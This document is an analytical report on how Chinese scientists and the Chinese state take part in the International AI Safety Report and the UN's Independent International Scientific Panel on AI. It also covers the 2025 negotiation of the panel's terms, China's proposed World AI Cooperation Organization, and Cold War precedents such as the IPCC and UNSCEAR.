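# China's participation in international scientific assessments of AI

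## Which bodies assess AI for governments, and who takes part from China?

Two international bodies review the science of artificial intelligence for governments, and both include researchers from China. One is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the United Kingdom commissioned after hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

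Both bodies produce scientific assessments, reports in which experts review existing research on a question for governments. The experts judge how strong the evidence is and describe where specialists agree and disagree, but they don't do new research or prescribe policy. Governments can therefore accept the same account of the evidence even if they differ on whether or how strictly to regulate AI. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988.

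Chinese involvement in this work takes three forms, which commentators often confuse. Individual scientists write, advise and comment. The Chinese state nominates experts, issues statements and votes at the UN. The Group of 77 and China, a UN bloc of 134 developing countries with which Beijing aligns itself, negotiates texts, and its positions do not always match Beijing's. Membership lists are good evidence of scientists' involvement but much weaker evidence of the state's.

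### How the Safety Report works

The countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support a shared review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The review covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the working rules. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for each report and makes the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, a group of prominent researchers who guide the writers. Reports must stay neutral on policy and must not recommend any policies.

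Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended Bletchley may nominate one member, as may the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a consolidated draft, and the writers took up those later reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach.

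When nominees disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides, and a nominee who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Any government's nominee, including China's, can therefore dispute a sentence and publicly dissent from it, but cannot block it.

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out topics that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report partly to complement the UN Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, down from 30. The United States, which had a nominee in the 2024 and 2025 editions, is no longer among them, while China still is.

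### How the UN Panel works

The idea of a UN panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. In September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel. Two of its members were Chinese. They were Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is also China's nominee to the Safety Report. The Global Times interviewed Zhang as "one of the only two Chinese experts" on the body in *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). The body made its recommendation collectively, so the recommendation does not show what either of them argued for.

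Governments accepted the proposal that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. After further bargaining the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is the UN Panel's founding text, and its main terms are these:

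- Forty members serve for three years in their personal capacity.
- They issue one summary report a year, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter thematic briefs.
- They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of governments and others, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.
- Their work covers the non-military domain only.
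- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after appointment.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee.

The limit on members of the same nationality was added late. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in July 2025 limited only how many members could share an affiliation, so several researchers from one country could have joined if they worked in different places. The final text allows each country at most two seats, and China, Germany and the United States each hold two.

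Guterres invited applications for the panel in October 2025. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then put forward a single list of 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them over the objection of the United States. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

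The resolution also directed Guterres to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. The UN's public list does not show which members had government backing, so it does not establish whether Beijing nominated the two Chinese nationals, supported them informally or had no part in their candidacies.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that each panel member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, gave money or in-kind support. Neither China nor the United States is on the list of donors.

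It is less clear how the members settle disputes among themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces this to the resolution, a vague text that left the rules of procedure open because governments could not agree on detailed operating principles. The Safety Report's rules came out three months before its first publication.

Bengio's writers draft the Safety Report, and government nominees comment on it. The UN Panel's 40 members write its report themselves, so its two Chinese members have a more direct role in the text than China's nominee has in the Safety Report.

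### The Chinese participants in the Safety Report

Six people from institutions in mainland China currently hold a named role in one of the two bodies. Nobody from China serves in both, although some scientists from other countries do, including Balaraman Ravindran of India and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil.

| Person | Institution | Role | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Safety Report, Expert Advisory Panel | Chinese government |
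| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Safety Report, senior adviser | The Chair |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Safety Report, senior adviser | The Chair |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI | Safety Report, writing group | The Chair |
| Song Haitao | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute | UN Panel, member | UN Secretary-General and General Assembly |
| Wang Jian | Zhejiang Lab | UN Panel, member | UN Secretary-General and General Assembly |

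Yi Zeng is the only one of the four in the Safety Report whom the Chinese government nominated. He comments on the report and also advises the government on AI. He is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation, where he studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and safety. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, also lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of a national committee for AI governance. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* places that committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology and dates his membership to 2019.

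Zeng has publicly expressed stronger views on the dangers of AI than ordinary government statements do. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI, notes that he signed two open letters in 2023. One called for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and the other said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a March 2024 interview, he said that a future superintelligence might far exceed human intelligence. He signed the letters as an individual, and China's choice of him as nominee does not commit Beijing to either one. His name is on the lists for 2024, 2025 and 2026, which suggests that signing them did not disqualify him.

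Almost nothing is publicly known about what Zeng has done in the position. The secretariat collects the nominees' comments, but the published editions do not reproduce them or show which ones changed the text. Only a formal dissent would appear in print. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes an appendix of differing views, but every entry comes from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the tone too negative and asked for more on human rights. Zeng may have agreed with the draft, won the changes he wanted, or preferred not to object in print.

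Nominees are also expected to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. This kind of exchange may have influenced policy in China. Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that AI safety became a legitimate policy topic in Beijing partly because senior Chinese AI figures attended Bletchley and signed the extinction statement, though it ranked below economic growth. The research concerns international forums and statements in general and does not isolate the effect of the Safety Report.

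Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, won the Turing Award in 2000. Zhang was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before moving to Tsinghua. Before the Safety Report existed and Bengio chose them as advisers, both had written *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) with him, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper raised the prospect of humans irreversibly losing control of autonomous AI systems. Their presence shows that some of China's most senior computer scientists share Bengio's concerns, but it is little evidence of how common those concerns are among their colleagues, let alone in government.

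Kwan Yee Ng is the only one of the four who drafts text. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organisation, and has been in the writing group for all three publications. The contributor lists do not show who wrote which passages, so Ng's share of the writing is unknown.

The same four names appear in all three lists. Other Chinese participation grew in 2025 and then shrank in 2026. Bengio took no input from companies for the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) then listed Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, among its industry reviewers and acknowledged comments from Concordia AI. The 2026 acknowledgements mention neither organisation, and none of the 18 industry reviewers, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two South Korean firms, is a company from mainland China. Two contributors from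 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology are also no longer listed: Leila Khalatbari, a writer, and Pascale Fung, a senior adviser who had since joined Meta. Bengio and colleagues give no reason for Zhipu's absence.

### The Chinese members of the UN Panel

Song Haitao and Wang Jian, by contrast, have both built institutions and industries, and their official biographies contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

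Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he set up in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the university's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), the institute has helped start more than 20 technology companies. Song co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots and leads China's side of a BRICS working group on high-performance computing and AI. The closest work to AI safety that the university describes is a proposed international standard on safety requirements for humanoid robots, which concerns product safety. The university also praises Song for "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy.

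Wang founded and was the architect of Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. He belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. The provincial government founded the laboratory in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a new AI Experts Committee with Wang as chief expert. The committee's work includes promoting China's view of how AI should be governed, according to *Wuzhen Summit* (Jiang and Cao, 2024).

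Both men have helped put China's case abroad, and both have promised the UN to take no instructions from Beijing. These facts are compatible, since a scientist can sincerely share a government's general outlook and still judge evidence independently. Close ties to a state or a company are also common on the UN Panel. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and the Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. But outsiders cannot easily check whether members keep such a promise. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the whole Panel on this point in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, writing that its first report leaves unresolved how the members' independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated".

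Wang's background illustrates the complaint. The preliminary report describes Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly released AI models, as an important part of the global supply of such models. Resolution 79/325 requires Wang to disclose any interest he has in Alibaba, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosure, and the UN's biographies page contains no declarations for any member. Readers cannot tell whether he helped draft the passage on Qwen.

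The members' own views are just as hard to determine. They affirm "broad" agreement with a text that warns of possible catastrophic outcomes from AI, but add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Song and Wang are therefore co-authors of the warning, but no particular sentence can be taken as their own view. In China, a research centre at Fudan University has treated their membership as an act of the country, although under the resolution they represent only themselves. Their participation "reflects China's active engagement in UN multilateral AI governance", according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

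## What does the Chinese government want from a scientific panel on AI?

Above all, the Chinese government wants a scientific panel to help developing countries obtain and use AI. Since 2023 it has favoured the UN as the venue for international work on AI, and it backed the UN Panel before the General Assembly had decided how the panel would work. It has published much less about how far governments should control the scientists, which was a central question in the 2025 negotiations. The recorded demands for government control came from the Group of 77 and China as a bloc, and Beijing's own view of them is uncertain.

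### The Global AI Governance Initiative and its successors

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Contribution by China* (UNCTAD, 2025) contains the full text, which China later sent to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative's central principle is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". China therefore objects to "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The text names no country, but the second phrase fits American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

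The Initiative also stresses sovereignty. It says that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system.

On safety, China called for AI that "always remains under human control" and for a testing system based on risk levels, with different rules for different categories of AI. This testing examines particular AI systems, which is different from scientific assessment, and the Initiative does not propose an assessment body. China instead supported UN talks on "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on development, security and governance, a much broader job than the UN Panel's.

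The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security. The official English translation of the Initiative mostly uses "security" for it, while that of the Shanghai Declaration, which China's annual AI conference issued in July 2024, often uses "safety". The English wording alone does not show whether China means accidents, misuse or threats to the state.

In 2024, China's Shanghai Declaration described the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. In a capacity-building plan that September, China supported a UN framework for assessing AI risks that would take account of developing countries' interests. It also promised ten more training programmes by the end of 2025.

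The Shanghai conference issued the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. Article 11 explicitly supports the "establishment and early operation" of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. When China endorsed them, governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create both, but diplomats in New York were still arguing over the details.

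The placement of that endorsement suggests that China hoped the panel would help with development more than with safety. It appears in Article 11, which covers the Compact and the goal of helping developing countries close the digital divide. Article 10 covers AI safety, including risk assessment, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but gives the UN Panel no role in that work. Article 12 puts capacity-building "high on the agenda" and lists practical help such as joint laboratories, training and shared datasets.

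The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 a month later, and China welcomed it. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma Zhaoxu (2025) called it "a significant step forward" and set out five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". Most of them concern who takes part in governing AI and who benefits. Ma wanted more say for developing countries and warned against defining national security too broadly. None of the principles covers how a panel should choose its experts or judge evidence.

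By July 2026 China had become more specific about the risks of advanced AI. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued at the Shanghai conference and printed by the Chinese news site Jiemian, calls for leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence", for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for crisis management "on a global scale". Point 11 supports the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue in "playing their due roles" to build consensus, share good practice and secure equal rights for all countries. As in the Action Plan, the warnings about risk and the support for the panel appear in separate points. The statement is good evidence of the host's position, but it is not an agreed declaration, so the officials who attended from other countries did not necessarily endorse every line.

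### The negotiation of the UN Panel's terms

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on resolution 79/325. In March 2025 they circulated an outline that included a committee to select the panel's experts. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq's delegation delivered on 14 March, rejected that committee and proposed a different structure.

The Group wanted the panel to have three tiers, similar to the IPCC's: a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists. It argued that the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". The Group also asked for annual reports with quarterly digests, a focus on sustainable development, and fellowships or training for researchers from poorer countries.

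CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the first full draft, which came out five days later. The draft included little of the structure the Group wanted. The UN Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member Expert Committee, which would oversee all the panel's work, choose its research topics and name the heads of its working groups. The General Assembly would elect a larger Advisory Committee, but its members would only contribute to work led by the experts.

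The next draft moved somewhat closer to the Group's position. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), it added a "Plenary on AI", a new body of governments under the General Assembly that would discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. The draft kept a committee to appoint the experts, which the Group had opposed, but let states elect half of its members. The August text contains neither the Plenary nor the committee.

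| Stage in 2025 | Who would choose the experts | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March: proposal by the Group of 77 and China | States elect the bureau; an open, merit-based process selects the scientists | Sit in a plenary |
| 19 March: first draft | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Elect the advisers |
| 15 May: revised draft | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts; states elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General appoints half | Meet twice a year as the Plenary on AI and give the panel input |
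| 26 August: final text | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts; the General Assembly appoints them | Nominate candidates, appoint the members and hear updates up to twice a year |

The Group therefore did not get the plenary or the elected bureau it wanted, which would have given governments a permanent place inside the panel. It did get the selection committee removed, and governments kept a say in who joins. Those who wanted an independent panel got one that no body of governments oversees and whose reports do not need government approval.

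The Group joined the consensus with some reluctance. In a second *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), on the day of adoption, it warned that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its "core priorities". It put capacity-building first among these, and also listed a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Global Dialogue, and a "strong intergovernmental framework".

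There is less public evidence of what European and other Northern governments argued during the talks. Their later statements suggest that they resisted government influence. In June 2026 France's delegate told the UN Panel's co-chairs that France had sought to ensure their complete independence when governments were negotiating the panel's terms, according to a United Nations transcript. When the panel's members were appointed in February 2026, the European Union and 15 other countries called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". These remarks came after the outcome was known and do not show which clauses each government supported or opposed.

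China's own role in the negotiations is even harder to establish. Kenya represented the Group throughout the eight months of talks, and Iraq read out the Group's statements. A position shared by 134 countries is usually a compromise, and China may have pushed for the plenary, accepted it for the sake of unity or cared little about it. The Action Plan appeared during the talks, and Ma spoke a month after they ended. Neither text contains a request for a plenary, an elected bureau or government approval of reports. China probably supported the Group's proposal for government control, but there is no proof that it did.

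### What China has asked of the UN Panel

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China's representative urged them to make capacity-building a "core issue" in their work (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). China also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. At the same meeting, the United Kingdom focused on procedure, urging the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

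China's request was close to that of the wider bloc. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at that meeting, the Group said it wanted the panel to give impartial advice on fair access to AI and to assess risks and opportunities. It listed finance, technology transfer and access to data among the needs of developing countries.

China also works through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it co-chairs with Zambia and which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, comprises eighty countries and UN entities. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026), Fu told the group that its members should together "advance the Scientific Panel on AI" and the Global Dialogue to build consensus and "deliver practical outcomes". Fu spoke of the panel as if it were part of a development programme, useful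 if it leads to projects.

The difference between that aim and the panel's mandate became public on 19 June 2026, when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. The United Nations transcript is machine-made and contains errors, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the main exchange is clear. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked what the panel would recommend on access to technology and whether its first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio replied that the panel does not make recommendations, because if it did, it would be "very quickly politicized".

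China's representative spoke almost an hour after Bengio's answer and still asked for recommendations. China hoped that the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable", and wanted "pragmatic recommendations for AI development", especially for poorer countries. The speaker may have been reading from a text prepared before Bengio's answer. Even so, China had supported a resolution that limits the panel to "non-prescriptive" reports, and its request went beyond that limit.

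Other parts of the speech fit the mandate well. China endorsed the panel's "independence, objectivity, and professionalism" and asked it to identify good practice in international cooperation. The speaker warned against an "AI Iron curtain" and again asked for capacity-building to be a core item, along with the sharing of knowledge and open-source AI. The panel could, for example, review the evidence on which training schemes work without telling any government to pay for one. Such a request affects which topics the scientists study but leaves them free to reach their own conclusions.

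The bloc's statements are a poor guide to any one member's views, as India's speech at the same briefing shows. India aligned itself with Uruguay's statement, including its recommendations, but then urged the panel to avoid "policy prescription" and keep strictly to its mandate. Like China, India wanted more attention to development, and it asked that risks not become the panel's "sole focus".

No government can veto a finding through a sympathetic member. Bengio told the Assembly that any member who disagreed with the first report could not block the majority's view but could have the objection stated at the end of the report, an option nobody used.

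### WAICO and its relation to the UN

China is also founding its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, on the day the Action Plan appeared, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. Its aim is international cooperation that keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

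Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but not the United States, India or any EU country. The listed membership therefore differs from that of the Group of 77, which includes India but not Russia.

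The agreement does not appear to give WAICO any role in scientific assessment. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through it article by article. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among its members;
- cooperating on capacity-building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
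- cooperating on AI science and technology, including open-source projects;
- promoting global governance of AI and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

Cooperation on science could include joint research, and one of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but neither gives it a mandate to review the evidence for governments. Its two organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a scientific panel later, but that panel would answer to governments in a way that the UN Panel does not.

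China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. Ma looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Global Dialogue, and SESEC lists support for the UN among its three priorities. António Guterres attended the signing, and *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. China's account holds up for scientific assessment, because WAICO has no function that competes with the UN Panel's.

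WAICO could more easily become a rival in setting rules and standards. SESEC sees it as the result of a long Chinese effort to build an "alternative governance architecture", and as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD's principles. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China wants to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones, and links WAICO to that ambition.

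These two accounts can both be true. The Carnegie Endowment expects WAICO to complement China's work at the UN, but adds that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. On this view, China could build support for its preferred rules among WAICO's members and then bring them to the Global Dialogue. Magliveras similarly argues that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its discussions. Magliveras adds that WAICO's work would also be hard to ignore if the UN Panel had to draft a legal instrument, but the panel would need a new mandate to do that.

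Chinese scholars tend to describe a system with the UN at its centre and other bodies around it. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), written at Fudan University for a forum at the Shanghai conference, treats the UN Panel as part of a stronger UN role and WAICO as a platform for the Global South. It stays close to the government's position, but two of its points raise questions about WAICO. It reports with approval that the BRICS countries rejected "fragmentation and duplication" in AI governance, which critics fear a new organisation with its own work on rules and standards would cause. It also warns that help for poorer countries must not create "new forms of technological dependency", a concern similar to SESEC's about Chinese standards.

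WAICO may also turn out to be mainly a display of Chinese leadership. Signing the agreement requires little of a country. According to Magliveras, it takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation could start quickly but with very few members, and its future would be in doubt if others did not follow. In July 2026 WAICO had not settled its leadership. China has made at least one concrete offer, 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries, which Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security research centre in Beijing, lists among the results of the Shanghai conference. Ratifications, members' budget contributions and the Council's first decisions will be better evidence of WAICO's importance than the number of signatures.

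## Did the IPCC bridge Cold War divides, and would its model work for AI?

The IPCC is weak evidence that shared science can bring rival powers together. It began work in November 1988, when East and West were already reconciling, and the Soviet Union dissolved soon after its first assessment. A UN committee on atomic radiation is a better precedent, because American and Soviet scientists sat on it through some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. The IPCC is more useful as a lesson in how to design an assessment. Its member governments approve the summaries of its reports, which makes the findings harder to dismiss but also lets any government weaken or delay them.

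### The case for an "IPCC for AI"

Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads AI at Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for an IPCC for AI two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), they argued that politicians needed to understand AI before regulating it. They proposed a panel that would report regularly on what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how fast they are improving. Computer scientists and researchers would run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats". It would do only scientific assessment, which they thought would protect it from conflicts of interest.

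The following week, a larger group that included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They wanted experts from around the world so that governments and companies everywhere would trust the results, and hoped that a successful panel "could pave the way for further cooperation". Slaughter and Chehadé (2023), in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, looked instead to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

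The full bridging argument goes further than these proposals, and Suleyman's two texts mention neither China nor the Cold War. In its strongest form, the argument is that rivals can agree on facts long before they agree on policy, because a government can accept a description of a danger without accepting limits on its own conduct. On this view, scientists who write together also learn whose judgement to trust and can stay in touch when diplomats do not, and a government that has approved a finding will struggle to deny it in later negotiations.

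That last step depends on governments approving the text, as they do in the IPCC. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to have the IPCC's authority but no diplomats, so it would have had to persuade governments through its expertise alone.

### What the Soviet role in the IPCC proves

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC and divided its work among three groups. EBSCO's *United Nations Creates a Panel to Study Climate Change* lists the British physicist John Houghton as chairman of Working Group I, on climate science, and the Soviet physicist Yuri Izrael as chairman of Working Group II, on the effects of climate change. An American official, Frederick Bernthal, chaired the third group, on responses. Izrael's group finished its report in June 1990. Soviet and Western scientists could therefore lead an assessment together and complete it.

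The timing makes it hard to credit the IPCC with much more. By December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. The Berlin Wall fell before the first assessment came out, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the second began. Better relations probably made the IPCC easier to set up, but little evidence suggests that it improved them.

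Weather scientists had also worked across the divide for decades. According to the American Institute of Physics's history of climate science, President Truman pressed Stalin about weather stations at the Potsdam Conference in 1945. By the 1960s both blocs were exchanging observations through the World Weather Watch, because each needed the other's data for its forecasts. The IPCC inherited this habit of cooperation. American and Chinese AI developers have no comparable need for each other's test results.

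Working together did not settle the scientific differences between Soviet and Western climatologists. The Soviets lacked fast computers, so they estimated the future climate by studying warm periods in the distant past, while Western groups relied more on computer models. Agreement came partly because the IPCC rejected the Soviet approach, which is a less encouraging precedent than if the two sides had persuaded each other. The same could happen in AI if American chip restrictions push Chinese researchers towards different methods.

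Although Izrael headed the Soviet weather service and held a senior international post, his views were also a poor guide to opinion in Moscow. EHNE's *From climate wars to climate change* notes that he left out human causes of climate change even when he referred to the 1985 Villach conference, where scientists had reached a consensus on them. Yet from 1989, others in the Soviet government had real concerns about human-made warming.

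### Earlier precedents: UNSCEAR and IIASA

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, amid public alarm over fallout from nuclear tests. Member states appoint its scientists, and both superpowers joined. According to the UN record of the debate, India doubted the balance of the proposed membership. Its delegate said that uncommitted countries "might be the best qualified", though without accusing American or Soviet scientists of bias, and asked for the inclusion of Egypt and Mexico, which both got seats.

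The committee unanimously approved its first report in June 1958. The UN Information Service Vienna credits the committee's reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Yasuhito Sasaki, a later chairman, recalled that governments had been "very hesitant to talk about radiation" and that it was one place where they exchanged information.

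This is the UN's own account, but public protest and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also pushed the superpowers towards a treaty. On a more sceptical reading, governments created the committee to delay a test ban, and they did take another eight years to agree on one.

UNSCEAR still supports the bridging argument better than the IPCC does, since it shows that military rivals can agree on the effects of a weapon. Agreement was easier because fallout crossed borders, and any country could measure it in its own rain, soil and milk. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but they cannot measure an unreleased one from abroad. The Partial Test Ban Treaty also restricted the superpowers less than it seemed to, since they could continue testing underground.

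China's history with UNSCEAR shows that such a body has little influence over a country that isn't a member. The government in Beijing had no seat at the UN in 1963, when it rejected the test ban treaty, and it tested its first atomic bomb the next year. China later joined the committee, and by 2006 the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, listed it with Russia and the United States among the 21 states that appointed scientists to the committee.

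Scientific organisations from East and West, including the American and Soviet academies, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna in 1972. Its staff did joint research on problems such as energy and pollution, so it resembled a shared laboratory more than a scientific assessment. It was still exposed to politics. The Reagan administration ended US government support in the early 1980s, and a private American academy took over the country's membership.

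### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC has 195 member countries and works by consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes its structure and review process. A report passes through these steps:

1. Governments agree on the outline, budget and timetable.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau, a group of scientists elected by the member countries, nominate authors. The Bureau selects them.
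3. The authors review published research and write a first draft, which outside experts review.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft.
5. Governments review the final draft of the short Summary for Policymakers.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the much longer report behind it as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.
7. After all three working groups have finished, authors combine their findings in a synthesis report, and governments approve its summary line by line too.

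Governments therefore control the wording of the summary, which most officials read, but have much less control over the chapters. The authors attend the approval meeting and can reject wording that contradicts the evidence in those chapters.

Government approval can weaken a text even when the underlying science is unchanged. At the Berlin session in April 2014, governments removed several figures from a summary because middle-income countries objected to grouping countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the longer technical material. In a milder case in February 2025, India and Saudi Arabia opposed putting "tipping points" in a chapter title while governments were agreeing the outline of the next report on climate science. After private talks, delegates kept the phrase but placed it at the end of a much longer title, after "critical thresholds".

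Approval also does not stop a government from leaving. American delegates helped approve the summaries of the sixth assessment between 2021 and 2023. Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025), in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*, report that the United States missed the February 2025 session, its first absence in the IPCC's history. By January 2026 Carbon Brief, a climate news site, was analysing a US exit from the IPCC. Approval makes a finding harder to deny, but a new administration willing to accept the consequences can still deny it.

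Neither AI body asks governments to approve its text, as the comparison shows.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors? | The elected Bureau, from nominations | The Chair | The UN Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line for summaries | The Chair | The members |
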